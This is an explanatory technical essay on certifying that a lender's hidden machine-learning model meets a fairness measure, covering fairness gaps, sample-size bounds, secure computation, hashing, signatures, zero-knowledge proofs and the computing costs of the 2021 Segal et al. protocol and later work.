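# Certifying model fairness without revealing the model, by secure computation and zero-knowledge proofs

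## Why certify a model without seeing it, and with what tools?

Companies use machine-learning models, programs that learn a rule from past cases, to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. In confidential fairness certification, an outside party tests whether such a model treats groups of people alike and vouches for the result, while the company keeps the model secret. This requires statistical measures of fairness and cryptographic methods for computing on hidden data.

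Consumer lending illustrates the need. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest settled a case with the state of Massachusetts, which had alleged, among other things, that Earnest failed to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*).

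Outsiders can run such tests if the lender cooperates. The law firm Relman Colfax spent three years as independent monitor of Upstart, a lending platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans. In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, Relman Colfax (2024) reported approval disparities for Black applicants in an earlier version of the model, and called the arrangement unique because of how much data and other information Upstart had made available. A lender that treats its model as a trade secret may well refuse such access, and applicants would then have to rely on the lender's own claim that the model is fair.

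### Who hides what from whom

Segal, Adi and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*, describe three parties to the problem. The model owner, here the lender, has spent money on data, expertise and computing time, and wants to use the model without revealing it. The client, here the applicant, wants a decision and assurance that the model behind it passed a fairness test, but does not want to disclose private income and debts in return for only a promise. The regulator has to vouch for the model to people who will never see it. It holds a test set of cases with known outcomes and group membership, and wants to know how differently the model treats the groups.

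The regulator often needs to keep its test cases secret, because a lender that knew them beforehand could train a model to behave well on those cases and badly elsewhere. The regulator should not learn the model or anything about an individual client's application or the decision on it.

The poster for *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* gives two practical reasons for having a regulator: a fairness test needs special data, and it can take a lot of computing. The design allows for many regulators, and a client can choose among them or even act as the regulator.

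Segal and colleagues assume that the model owner will try anything, including getting an unfair model past the test, swapping the certified model for another afterwards, and spying on clients' inputs. They assume that the regulator and the client follow the protocol, though both may try to work out the model from what they receive. The cryptography therefore does not protect against a regulator who knowingly signs certificates for bad models.

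### Three measures of a fairness gap

To test whether a model treats groups "alike", the regulator needs a number. Segal and colleagues compute some rate, such as the error rate, for each group and call the largest difference between any two groups the fairness gap. This gap is defined over the whole population the model will be used on. A regulator with a finite test set can only estimate it, and the estimate is called the empirical fairness gap. Segal and colleagues use three versions of the gap.

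- Overall risk equality compares error rates. For each group, take the probability that the model's prediction is wrong; the gap is the largest difference between two groups.
- Equalized odds compares error rates separately for each true label, so in lending once among people who repay and once among people who do not. The gap is the largest difference between two groups for either label.
- Demographic parity ignores whether the predictions are right. It compares how often each group receives each prediction, for example how often the model says "approve".

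A made-up mortgage example from *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) helps to distinguish the three. A bank has records of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 of whom repaid on time, and 2,000 young workers, 200 of whom did. Suppose a first model correctly judges 90% of the good payers and 90% of the bad payers in both groups. It then approves 1,800 good and 400 bad payers among the experienced workers, and 180 of each among the young. A second model, whose counts Bargh and colleagues tabulate, amounts to a lottery, approving 30% of good and bad payers alike in both groups.

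| | Experienced | Young | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: wrong overall | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| First model: wrong on good payers | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| First model: wrong on bad payers | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| First model: approved | 36.7% | 18% | 18.7 |
| Lottery: wrong overall | 43.3% | 34% | 9.3 |
| Lottery: wrong on good payers | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Lottery: wrong on bad payers | 30% | 30% | 0 |
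| Lottery: approved | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The first model fully satisfies overall risk equality and equalized odds but misses demographic parity by almost 19 points. The lottery, which no bank would want to use for lending, fully satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. It makes more errors on the experienced group only because that group has more good payers to turn away.

Let p be the share of a group that repays, t the share of good payers whom the model approves, and f the share of bad payers whom it approves. The group's approval rate is p·t + (1 − p)·f. Equalized odds requires the same t and the same f in both groups, so their approval rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(t − f). For the first model, this is (0.333 − 0.1) × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.187. A model that satisfies equalized odds therefore also satisfies demographic parity only if the groups repay at equal rates or if it approves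 good and bad payers at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result and recommend checking the groups' base rates before relying on demographic parity.

Segal and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a neural network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, with ethnicity as the group. The gap in error rates was 0.007 and the equalized-odds gap 0.017, but the demographic-parity gap was 0.083, above their limit of 0.05. The demographic-parity gap was large partly because one gender makes up about 59% of the pictures in the larger ethnic group and 48% in the smaller. They then deliberately spoiled the training by showing the network fewer pictures from the smallest combination of ethnicity and gender. The gap in error rates grew almost fivefold, to 0.034, but the demographic-parity gap shrank to 0.039, so a regulator who looked only at demographic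 parity would have preferred the spoiled model.

The choice of fairness criterion also affects lenders' profits. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores. In one of its profit calculations, a single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity.

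The law does not settle which fairness measure to use. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, call the selection an unavoidable normative choice. They point out that the EU's AI Act does not specify how providers should measure bias, though its duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. In the United States, even the relevance of unequal outcomes is disputed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from the federal credit rules in April 2026, on the ground that the underlying statute does not provide for disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Two organisations sued over the change in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A certificate of fairness that did not name its measure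 would therefore be close to meaningless, and in the 2021 protocol the regulator signs the name of the measure along with the thresholds.

### The cryptographic tools

A lender could pass the test with one model and then use another to decide on loans. A hash function makes this swap detectable by turning a file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. Segal and colleagues fingerprint the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights fill a long file, so the researchers hash it block by block and then hash the results in pairs until one value remains (a Merkle-tree hash).

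The digital signature shows who vouched for that fingerprint. The regulator keeps a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key, which anyone can use to check that a signature was made with the signing key. Forging a signature without the signing key is not feasible. When a model passes, the regulator signs its fingerprint, and that signature is the certificate.

EPFL, the Swiss technical university, defines a commitment by two properties: others cannot see the value, and the party that committed to it cannot change it later. A model owner who commits to a model before the test begins therefore cannot swap in one that would do better. The 2021 protocol uses the model's fingerprint as the commitment, since a model has so many unpredictable weights that nobody can realistically reconstruct it from the fingerprint.

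Secure computation lets parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the agreed outputs. Each party may get a different output, as NIST's *Multi-Party Computation (MPC) and Threshold schemes* explains. In the textbook example, which Andrew Yao posed in 1982 and *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) retells, two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. In the same way, a regulator can test a lender's model for fairness. The secret inputs are the lender's model and the regulator's test set, and the output is whether the model passes. If an applicant's file replaces the test set, the applicant can get a prediction while the model stays hidden.

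Kilbertus and colleagues split each secret number into two shares, so that two parties can calculate with it even though neither knows it. To share a value z, its holder draws a random number r and gives r to one party and z − r to the other, using arithmetic that wraps around at 2^64. Either share alone could belong to any value. If each party adds its shares of two secrets, the results are shares of the sum, so the parties can add secrets without revealing them. Multiplication takes extra work, but the parties can then build a whole calculation from additions and multiplications.

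In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true, and the verifier learns nothing else. NIST gives the example of an RSA signing key, whose holder can prove that a large public number in the key is the product of two suitable primes without disclosing them. For a lender, the secret would be the model, and the statement might be that the model in a given commitment produced a given applicant's answer.

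Secure computation and zero-knowledge proofs can both keep a model hidden, but they differ in whose data can stay secret. With secure computation, a lender and an applicant can jointly run the lender's model on the applicant's file without either seeing the other's input. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender runs the model alone, on data it can read, and then proves that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the model. An applicant who relies on such a proof would therefore first have to show the lender the application, and a regulator would have to show the lender its test cases.

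*Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (Bontekoe, Karastoyanova and Turkmen, 2023) describes secure computation as a way to keep distributed data confidential, and zero-knowledge proofs as a way to make one party's local computation verifiable, possibly by the public. With secure computation alone, an applicant could not tell whether the lender had used the certified model, so Segal and colleagues add the hash and the signature.

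Segal and colleagues use secure computation for both the fairness test and every prediction. They considered having the client give its data to the model owner, who would then prove that the answer is fair, but they judged the zero-knowledge proofs then available "prohibitively expensive". Researchers have since built fairness systems that use zero-knowledge proofs.

### From fair training to testing finished models

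Segal and colleagues first posted their paper in September 2020 and presented it in May 2021 at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They name *Blind Justice*, from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICML, as the most relevant earlier work. *Blind Justice* already involves a company, a regulator and users, and the regulator keeps a hash of the approved model.

Kilbertus and colleagues started from a different concern, the privacy of users' sensitive data. Checking for disparate impact requires each person's sex or ethnicity, but people may not want to tell the company, and European data-protection law restricts the collection of some such data. In the proposed scheme, each user splits the sensitive attribute into two shares, one for the company and one for the regulator, so that neither can read it alone. The company and regulator can use the shares together to check a model or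 train one under a fairness constraint. They can also settle disputed decisions, as when an applicant refused a mortgage asks the regulator to verify that the certified model gives the same answer.

Kilbertus and colleagues trained logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, under the p%-rule. This rule is similar to demographic parity but uses the ratio of two groups' approval rates instead of the difference. (The first mortgage model above would score 49%.) On a laptop, ten passes over the training data took between 1 and 111 minutes, depending on the dataset. Checking a trained model took less than a second.

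Segal and colleagues (2021) have a regulator test the outputs of any finished model, including a deep neural network, so an owner can seek a certificate for a model that wasn't trained with fairness in mind. Their scheme gives a statistical guarantee for the test, which *Blind Justice* (2018) lacked, and checks the certificate at every prediction instead of waiting for a complaint. It also allows for a model owner who cheats during the protocol, whereas the security proof for training in *Blind Justice* covers only parties who follow the protocol. However, the regulator holds its test cases unencrypted, including group membership, so somebody must have given it the kind of data that Kilbertus and colleagues wanted to keep from everyone.

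## What can a regulator conclude from a model's answers alone?

A regulator who sees only a hidden model's answers to a set of test cases can compute only the empirical fairness gap (EFG), which is the gap in that sample. The certificate has to cover everyone on whom the company will use the model. If the EFG is 0.03 and the limit is 0.05, the gap in the whole population may also be within the limit, or it may be over the limit and the sample happened to show a smaller one. Testing more cases makes such a misleading sample less likely, and Segal and colleagues calculate how many cases are enough.

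### The rule and its proof

The regulator first chooses a limit ε for the fairness gap and an acceptable probability δ of wrongly passing a model. Let |G| be the number of groups, |Y| the number of labels (two, if people either repay or don't) and m the number of test cases in the smallest group. Under Claim 1 of the 2021 paper, the regulator can certify the model if the EFG is below ε and

m ≥ 2/(ε − EFG)² · ln(2|G||Y|/δ).

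Halving the distance between the EFG and the limit quadruples the number of cases needed. A smaller δ or more groups increases that number much less, because it depends on each only through a logarithm.

The proof is easiest to follow for error rates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, a group's observed error rate over m independent cases differs from its true error rate by more than s with probability at most 2·exp(−2ms²). Segal and colleagues set s to half the remaining distance, (ε − EFG)/2. With as many cases as Claim 1 requires, the probability of a larger difference is at most δ/(|G||Y|) for each group.

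By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every group's observed rate is within s of its true rate. By the triangle inequality, the true rates of two groups then differ by at most the observed difference plus s for each group, which is EFG + 2s, or ε.

There is a slip in this argument. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a margin that someone fixes before looking at the data, but here s contains the EFG, which the regulator computes from the same data. A lucky sample lowers the EFG and so widens the margin. To repair the proof, fix the margin from the sample size alone:

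t = √(2 ln(2|G||Y|/δ)/m).

By Hoeffding's inequality, each group's measured rate is off by more than t/2 with probability at most δ/(|G||Y|). The same two steps then show that the true gap is at most EFG + t with probability at least 1 − δ. The regulator passes the model if EFG + t ≤ ε. Solving this for m gives the same condition as Claim 1, so the rule is still valid and only its proof has to change.

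Under the same conditions, the repaired version also gives a lower bound of EFG − t on the true gap. A regulator can therefore show that a model breaks the limit only if its EFG exceeds ε + t. If the EFG is between ε − t and ε + t, the regulator cannot determine from the data whether the model meets the limit.

The probability δ limits how often an unfair model passes the test, which is different from the chance that a certified model is unfair. With δ = 0.05, at most about five in a hundred models over the limit will pass, but if every model submitted to the regulator were over the limit, every certificate issued would be wrong.

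### How many cases that takes

Segal and colleagues work through an example with 100 groups, a limit of 0.1, δ = 0.2 and an EFG of 0.05. They calculate about 6,800 cases per group, while Claim 1 with two labels gives about 6,080. The figures differ because the example uses ln(2|G|/δ²) where Claim 1 has ln(2|G||Y|/δ). They consider their figure not far from the size of existing training sets, but it covers only one group. All 100 groups require more than 600,000 cases under either formula, and the regulator and the model owner have to run each case as a query in a secure computation.

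A δ of 0.2 is also lax, since up to one in five models over the limit could pass. Cutting it to 0.05 would raise the requirement only to about 7,190 per group. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.075 would raise it far more, to about 24,300.

A regulator might save queries by checking the answers one at a time and stopping once the evidence is clear. It cannot simply apply Claim 1 after every answer, because each extra check raises the chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to a wrong conclusion. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tests for an auditor who reveals one case at a time from a fixed pool and tries to reach a reliable decision with as few queries as possible.

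### Trying again after a failure

A model owner who fails certification can change the model and apply again. If the regulator reuses the same secret cases, the owner has already learned something about them from the first attempt. How much it has learned depends on what the regulator discloses. In the 2021 protocol, the owner learns only whether it gets a certificate.

Suppose the owner submits models one at a time and stops at the first pass. It submits another model only after a failure, so it could list all k models before hearing any result, which makes the list independent of the secret cases. Each unfair model on the list passes with probability at most δ, so by the union bound the probability that any of them passes is at most kδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 at twenty attempts and no longer guarantees anything.

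If the regulator plans for repeated attempts, it can correct for them with a modest increase in test cases. To allow twenty attempts and keep the overall bound at 0.05, it can test each model at δ = 0.0025, which takes 59% more cases with two groups and two labels.

The bound weakens if the regulator discloses more than pass or fail. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that if someone chooses their next step based on one of N possible answers about a dataset, the probability of a bad outcome rises at most N-fold. A regulator who reported the gap to three decimal places would give one of about a thousand possible answers, so the bound for the next model would be about 1,000δ. The kδ bound also requires the regulator to retire the cases after the first pass, because an owner who kept submitting models could collect a mixed record of passes and failures,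 and k attempts allow 2^k such records.

An owner could also take a rejected model to another regulator, since the 2021 design allows more than one. If each of k regulators has its own secret cases, the chance that an unfair model passes at least one regulator's test is again up to kδ. The client sees only the certificate the owner chooses to show.

### What the experiments could certify

Segal and colleagues tested the rule on six datasets, with δ = 0.05 and limits of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. UTKFace and LFW also contain photographs of faces, from which the model predicts gender, with ethnicity as the group. Colored-MNIST contains handwritten digits in red or white, and the model predicts whether a digit is below five, with color as the group. Adult Income contains personal data, from which the model predicts high or low income, with gender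 as the group. TIMIT contains voice recordings, from which the model predicts the speaker's gender, with dialect as the group.

For CelebA, UTKFace and Colored-MNIST, they also tampered with the training to get a biased model. The table gives the gaps in error rates and the number of cases per group that Claim 1 requires for a limit of 0.05.

| Model | EFG | Cases needed per group | Result at ε = 0.05 |
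|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 0.001 | 4,230 | Passed |
| CelebA | 0.007 | 5,490 | Passed |
| UTKFace | 0.012 | 7,030 | Too few cases |
| CelebA, biased | 0.034 | 39,650 | Too few cases |
| TIMIT | 0.040 | 101,500 | Too few cases |
| LFW | 0.049 | About 10 million | Too few cases |
| UTKFace, biased | 0.093 | None would do | Gap above limit |
| Adult Income | 0.108 | None would do | Gap above limit |
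| Colored-MNIST, biased | 0.450 | None would do | Gap above limit |

UTKFace shows how much certification depends on the size of the smallest group. The researchers kept half of its 14,604 pictures for testing, which left about 2,260 in the smaller group. Even a model with no gap would have needed 4,060. The UTKFace model did pass at a limit of 0.075, which requires about 2,210 cases if |Y| is left out of the formula, as the proof permits for error rates, and 2,560 if it is included.

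LFW has only 559 pictures in its minority group. With so few, the repaired upper bound on the true gap is 0.18. Segal and colleagues note that they could certify the model at a limit of 0.2.

The biased CelebA model fails certification even though its gap is below the limit. Certifying it would take about 39,650 cases per group, and the smaller group has only about 30,000 pictures in the entire dataset. Because the model's true gap may well be within the limit, a regulator would be wrong to publish such a failure as a finding of unfairness.

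Some of these requirements are higher than necessary because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a model that is wrong half the time. The biased CelebA model is wrong on about 3% of pictures, and inequalities that account for low error rates could reduce the requirements several-fold.

The choice of fairness measure changes the results too. The regular CelebA model passed on error rates and equalized odds but failed on demographic parity. Equalized odds needs at least twice as many cases, because the regulator must have enough in every combination of group and true label. Only CelebA had enough cases at a limit of 0.05. The Colored-MNIST model failed even though its equalized-odds gap was only 0.022, because it would have needed almost 13,000 cases per combination. Segal and colleagues suggest that regulators consider the available data when they choose a definition of fairness.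 This is sensible, but it could tempt a regulator to choose whichever measure is easiest to certify.

### Testing on cases the owner already knows

Cases with known outcomes are expensive to collect, and a regulator may have none that the owner hasn't seen. The regulator then can't use Claim 1, because its proof requires cases that are independent of the model.

Segal and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator randomly alter each known case. They rotate and crop pictures, blank out some pixels and add noise, while keeping the gender and ethnicity recognisable to a person. The owner may know what kinds of alteration to expect, but must settle on a model before the regulator draws the random numbers. Changing only the first few pixels every time would not work, because a model could ignore them and recognise the memorised picture from the rest.

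To get from altered cases to the population, the researchers assume what they call "detectable fairness". For a given class of models, method of alteration and threshold α, they assume that any model in the class with a gap of at most α on altered cases has a gap of at most ε on ordinary cases. Their Claim 2 then works like Claim 1, but tests against α instead of ε. If the EFG on altered cases is below α by a large enough margin for the number of cases, the regulator can certify the model as ε-fair.

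This comes close to assuming what the test should show. The regulator wants to know whether good behaviour on altered versions of known cases carries over to new people, and the assumption is that it does. The argument isn't strictly circular, because the assumption might be true of some class of models, and experiments could support it. But the regulator sees only answers, so it cannot tell whether the owner's model belongs to that class, and an owner who wants to cheat will look for a model that does not. To check the assumption for a particular model, the regulator would have to measure that model's gap on fresh cases, and with enough of those it could use Claim 1 directly.

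Another weakness in the proof of Claim 2 is that Segal and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality as if the altered pictures were a new sample from the population. Only the alterations are new, because the pictures still show the people on whom the owner trained the model. The inequality therefore supports conclusions only about the model's average behavior over all possible alterations of those pictures. To draw conclusions about the population, the regulator needs a stronger assumption than the one in the paper.

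The experiments offer some support for the idea. On altered pictures, the regular and biased models had these gaps in error rates:

| | Regular model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 0.027 | 0.139 |
| Colored-MNIST | 0.007 | 0.340 |
| CelebA | 0.010 | 0.033 |

In each dataset, some threshold α would separate the two models, but the researchers could not determine its value. A single value looks unlikely to work for all datasets. When the researchers trained on only half of UTKFace, the regular model's gap rose to 0.036, above that of the biased CelebA model. Altering the pictures more often did not help. As the frequency of each alteration rose from 25% to 75%, the regular UTKFace model's accuracy fell from 97% to 92%, and the difference between the two models' gaps shrank from 0.15 to 0.10. A regulator would presumably have to find α for each dataset by training fair and unfair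 models on it, and would again need fresh data to tell which models were fair.

These biased models were also easy cases for the test, because the researchers had trained them on skewed data and not to pass it. When Segal and colleagues tried to fool the test on UTKFace, the model's accuracy fell from 91.44% to 81.9%. That is encouraging, but a determined owner may find a better method than theirs.

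Later work gives little reason to rely on known data. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (ICML, a machine-learning conference, 2025) shows that companies could easily fool a regulator who relies on a public dataset. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that certificates based on known audit data can fail to hold on fresh data.

### Fixing the model before drawing the cases

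Luck and colleagues also propose a remedy, which depends on the order of events:

1. The model owner commits to its model and sends the commitment to the regulator.
2. The regulator draws fresh cases at random from the population and sends them to the owner.
3. The owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model in the commitment passes the test on those cases.

The owner cannot change the model after seeing the cases. The cases are therefore independent of the model, as Hoeffding's inequality requires, even though the owner reads them all. In the 2021 test on altered data, the owner already had to choose a model before the regulator drew the alterations. Luck and colleagues apply the same order to the cases themselves, and no longer need to assume anything about how the model was trained.

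Their theorem covers any property that a regulator can test on a sample. Suppose the test wrongly passes a bad model with probability at most p. Then a cheating owner can get a bad model through the whole protocol with probability at most p plus the small error of the proof system, unless the owner can open one commitment as two different models, which should be infeasible. For accuracy, 10,000 cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within 0.02, and 40,000 to within 0.01. In either case, the chance that the estimate is further off is at most 0.001.

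For demographic parity with two groups, Luck and colleagues arrive at what is in effect the repaired Claim 1, in which the model passes if EFG + t ≤ ε. They also give honest owners a guarantee that Claim 1 lacks: a model whose true gap is at most ε − 2t will pass with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 0.05, a model with a true gap of 0.01 has at least a 95% chance of passing once the smaller group has about 21,900 cases. With far fewer cases, whether such a model passes may depend on chance.

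The private test of 2021 achieves independence by keeping the regulator's cases secret. They go into a secure computation, and the owner never sees them. The regulator can therefore reuse them, as long as it accounts for repeated attempts. With the commit-first protocol, the owner knows the cases after one audit, so the regulator has to collect new ones for the next. The regulator also has to show the owner the personal data in the cases, which may rule out some sources of data.

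The test cases must also stay secret outside the protocol. If they leak, or if the owner can buy the same records from the same supplier, the 2021 guarantee no longer holds, and the failure may go unnoticed. A leak after the owner has committed to its model does not harm that audit. But even if the owner commits first, a test on cases drawn from data it already has, such as a public dataset, shows only how the model behaves on that data.

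A regulator could combine the two approaches by taking a commitment first, then testing the model on hidden cases. Luck and colleagues mention secure computation and continuous audits on users' data as ways to avoid collecting fresh data for every audit. They leave the comparison of costs to future work.

Either way, the owner has to trust the regulator to draw the cases fairly, since a hostile regulator could pick ones on which the model does badly. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) adds coin tossing, a procedure in which both sides contribute to random numbers that neither can control, so neither can manipulate the test data.

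## How does the protocol keep the model hidden, and what does it cost?

In the 2021 protocol, the owner runs a secure computation on its model with the regulator to test fairness, and another with the client for each prediction. The parties write each calculation as a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations on bits, and run it on their hidden inputs.

### From the test to the certificate

The regulator first publishes its verification key. Clients must get this key from a source the model owner does not control, or the owner could sign its own model.

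Before the test, the regulator checks that it has enough cases to certify at least a model with no gap at all. If so, it tells the owner how many cases there will be. The owner then enters the model's weights into the secure computation, and the regulator enters the cases with their true labels. The circuit does the following:

1. It runs the model on every case.
2. It compares each prediction with the true label and adds up the errors in each group.
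3. It checks the condition for certification.
4. It computes the Merkle-tree hash of the weights.

The regulator receives the hash and a single bit, pass or fail. If the model passes, the regulator signs the hash together with ε, δ and the name of the fairness measure, and sends the signature to the owner. Because the test and the hash use the same input, the owner cannot have one model tested and another hashed.

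Almost all the computation goes into the predictions. The circuit can compare error counts directly, so it doesn't have to divide. With 6,000 cases in each of two groups, two labels, and ε and δ both at 0.05, a model passes if the groups' error counts differ by at most 53. To simplify the addition, Segal and colleagues let the owner know which positions in the list belong to which group, but the cases stay hidden.

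### The check at every prediction

When a client wants a prediction, the owner sends the client the regulator's signature. The two then run a secure computation, with the owner entering a model and the client entering its data. The client receives the prediction and the hash of the model that produced it, and the owner receives nothing. The client then checks on its own computer whether the signature is valid for this hash, ε, δ and fairness measure. If it isn't, the client rejects the prediction.

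Suppose a lender certifies model A and then uses model B. The client receives the hash of B, so the lender needs a valid signature on that hash. It would have to forge the signature or find a B with the same hash as A, and neither is feasible. The lender also cannot use B for the prediction and A for the hash, because the circuit computes both from the same input model.

The hash has to cover every weight. Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues (2021), in *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, changed a single parameter of a fair model and got an unfair one that was also more accurate. A check of only some weights could easily miss such a change. Because the hash covers every weight, a retrained model needs a new test and certificate, even if the retraining made it fairer.

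The protocol is awkward for lending. A lender has to know whether it has approved a loan, so the circuit would have to give the result to the lender as well as the applicant. The lender also cannot read the application, so an applicant could invent an income. Agrawal and colleagues point out that, similarly, nothing in the millionaires' problem stops a millionaire from lying about their wealth.

### Trust and leaks

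Segal and colleagues assume that only the model's owner might break the protocol's rules. The protocol therefore protects a client's data even if the owner sends malformed messages to discover it, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay hidden from a client who manipulates messages to extract them. A lender that serves the public can hardly count on every applicant to run unmodified software, so it would want a secure computation that withstands cheating by either side.

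Some information gets out even if everyone follows the rules:

- **The hash.** Anyone who has a copy of some model can check whether the owner uses it, and clients can tell when the owner changes models. The regulator receives the hash even if the model fails, and would recognise the same model if the owner submitted it again unchanged.
- **The network structure.** Secure computation of neural networks usually hides the weights but not the layout of the network or its activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers.
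- **The results.** Every prediction tells the client something about the model, and the protocol does not limit how many a client may collect. Pentyala, Melanson and colleagues (2022), in *PrivFair*, warn that even query access can leak specific information about the training data.

If the hash covers only the weights, as the 2021 paper assumes when estimating the protocol's overhead, an owner could run the certified weights in a network with an altered structure. The regulator should therefore also sign a description of the structure, which adds almost no work because the structure is already public.

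Segal and colleagues mention that the parties could hide the hash by signing and verifying inside the secure computation, but this would add considerable overhead. The parties could also save work by leaking more information, letting the regulator see which cases the model got right and calculate the gap itself.

The 2021 paper acknowledges that its security argument is only a sketch. The sketch shows that a successful swap would break the signature or the hash if the secure computation works like a trusted third party, but it doesn't formally define security for the whole protocol. The signature is also valid even if the test was careless, so clients have to trust the regulator's data as well as its honesty.

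### Does certification add only 25%?

Segal and colleagues argue that their framework makes sense only where the owner and client would use secure computation for predictions anyway. They therefore count only the extra work of hashing, which they measure in AND gates. Circuits on bits consist mostly of XOR and AND gates. When the parties hold shares of each bit, they can compute an XOR without communicating but must exchange messages to compute an AND, so the amount of work depends mostly on the number of AND gates.

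The researchers base their estimate for the hash on Keccak-f, the function at the core of the SHA-3 standard, which takes 1,600 bits and needs 38,400 AND gates, or 24 per bit. Combining the hashed blocks in pairs requires almost as many additional calls to Keccak-f, which doubles the count to 48 gates per bit. For the prediction, they assume that the network has 32-bit weights and uses each one once. Multiplying a weight by a 32-bit value takes 185 gates per bit of the weight, and adding the product to a running total takes another 6, for a total of 191. Since 48 is about 25% of 191, they conclude that certification adds about 25% to the gates needed for a secure prediction.

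A model with 10 million weights has 320 million bits. Hashing it takes about 15 billion AND gates, and one prediction takes 61 billion. During certification, the parties hash the model only once for all test cases, so with 10,000 cases the hash adds 0.0025% to the gates needed for the predictions. Every later prediction requires the whole hash again, even if the model hasn't changed.

This estimate is a gate count, and the paper gives no running times for the protocol. Correcting its figure for the hash changes little. SHA3-256 takes in only 1,088 new bits per call, because security requires that the input not directly alter the other 512 bits of its internal state. That raises the count to 35 gates per bit, which Agrawal and colleagues also give, or to 71 with a tree that combines hashes in pairs. But each hash has only 256 bits, so one call can combine four, and a tree built this way needs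 47 gates per bit, almost exactly the original figure.

The parties could hash the weights without a tree, since SHA3-256 can process a long file block by block at 35 gates per bit. But each call to Keccak-f could start only after the previous one finished. Keccak-f has 24 successive layers of AND gates, and in some protocols the parties exchange messages for each layer. In those protocols, hashing 10 million weights would take about 7 million rounds of messages, compared with a few hundred for the tree.

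The figure for the prediction is much too high. Its 185 gates per bit match the 32-bit multiplier in Tillich and Smart's *(Bristol Format) Circuits of Basic Functions Suitable For MPC and FHE*, which has 5,926 AND gates. Tillich and Smart describe these circuits as old and say that hand-optimised ones can be much smaller. The 64-bit multiplier in a newer collection, *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits* by Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues, has 8,128 AND gates. This matches the formula for ordinary binary long multiplication, 2n² − n for n bits, which gives 2,016 gates for 32 bits, or 63 per bit. Including the addition, a prediction takes about 65 gates per bit, or 21 billion for 10 million weights, and the hash adds 74%.

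Many networks, however, use each weight more than once. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and applies the same weights at every position. If the layer's output measures 56 by 56, it uses each weight 3,136 times, and hashing that weight takes negligible computation by comparison. The estimate also leaves out activation functions, which add computation to the prediction and reduce the hash's share. So for gate-by-gate computation, the 25% estimate is probably too high for an image network and too low for a simple network that scores loan applications.

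Faster methods of secure prediction change the comparison again, as Segal and colleagues expected. These methods multiply whole numbers without breaking them into bits, but SHA-3 still has to run bit by bit.

### What a secure prediction costs today

*Jaguar* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) runs a model's multiplications on encrypted numbers and uses secure computation for the activation functions. Over a simulated local network, one prediction with ResNet-18, an image model with about 12 million weights, took 8.6 seconds and 315 MiB of messages. The larger ResNet-50 took 32 seconds and 962 MiB. Over a slower long-distance connection, the times rose to 16 and 52 seconds. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) reports 3.6 seconds and 420 MiB for SqueezeNet, a much smaller model. Without encryption, an ordinary computer runs any of these models in a fraction of a second.

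Running 10,000 test cases one after another, at 8.6 seconds each, would take 24 hours and require about 3 TiB of messages. The 2021 paper's example with 100 groups needs more than 600,000 cases, which would take two months.

These figures do not include hashing the weights. In a common protocol, the two parties exchange four bits per AND gate. At that rate, hashing 10 million weights would take 7.7 GB of messages, more than 20 times what Jeong and colleagues' system needs for an entire ResNet-18 prediction. Their system also assumes that both parties follow the rules, so it lacks the protection against a cheating owner that the 2021 protocol requires.

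Pentyala and colleagues measured the overhead of such protection. Their library tests a hidden model on hidden data and gives the investigator the rates for each group. It does not issue certificates, though the researchers say it could be used with the 2021 scheme. They tested a credit-scoring model with 47 parameters on data from 200 people, and an emotion-recognition network with 1.48 million parameters on 56 pictures.

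| Who computes | Credit model | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties who follow the rules | 3.3 s | 5,866 s |
| Two parties, one of whom may cheat | 239 s | 42,745 s |
| Three servers that follow the rules | 1.4 s | 30 s |
| Three servers, one of which may cheat | 6.4 s | 199 s |

The predictions took all but 229 of the 42,745 seconds, or almost 13 minutes per picture. The researchers expect the time to grow in proportion to the number of cases, so testing 10,000 pictures would take 88 days with two parties, or 10 hours with three servers. The three-server protocols are much faster because they assume that at most one server is corrupt. The owner and regulator would therefore have to find a third party that colludes with neither.

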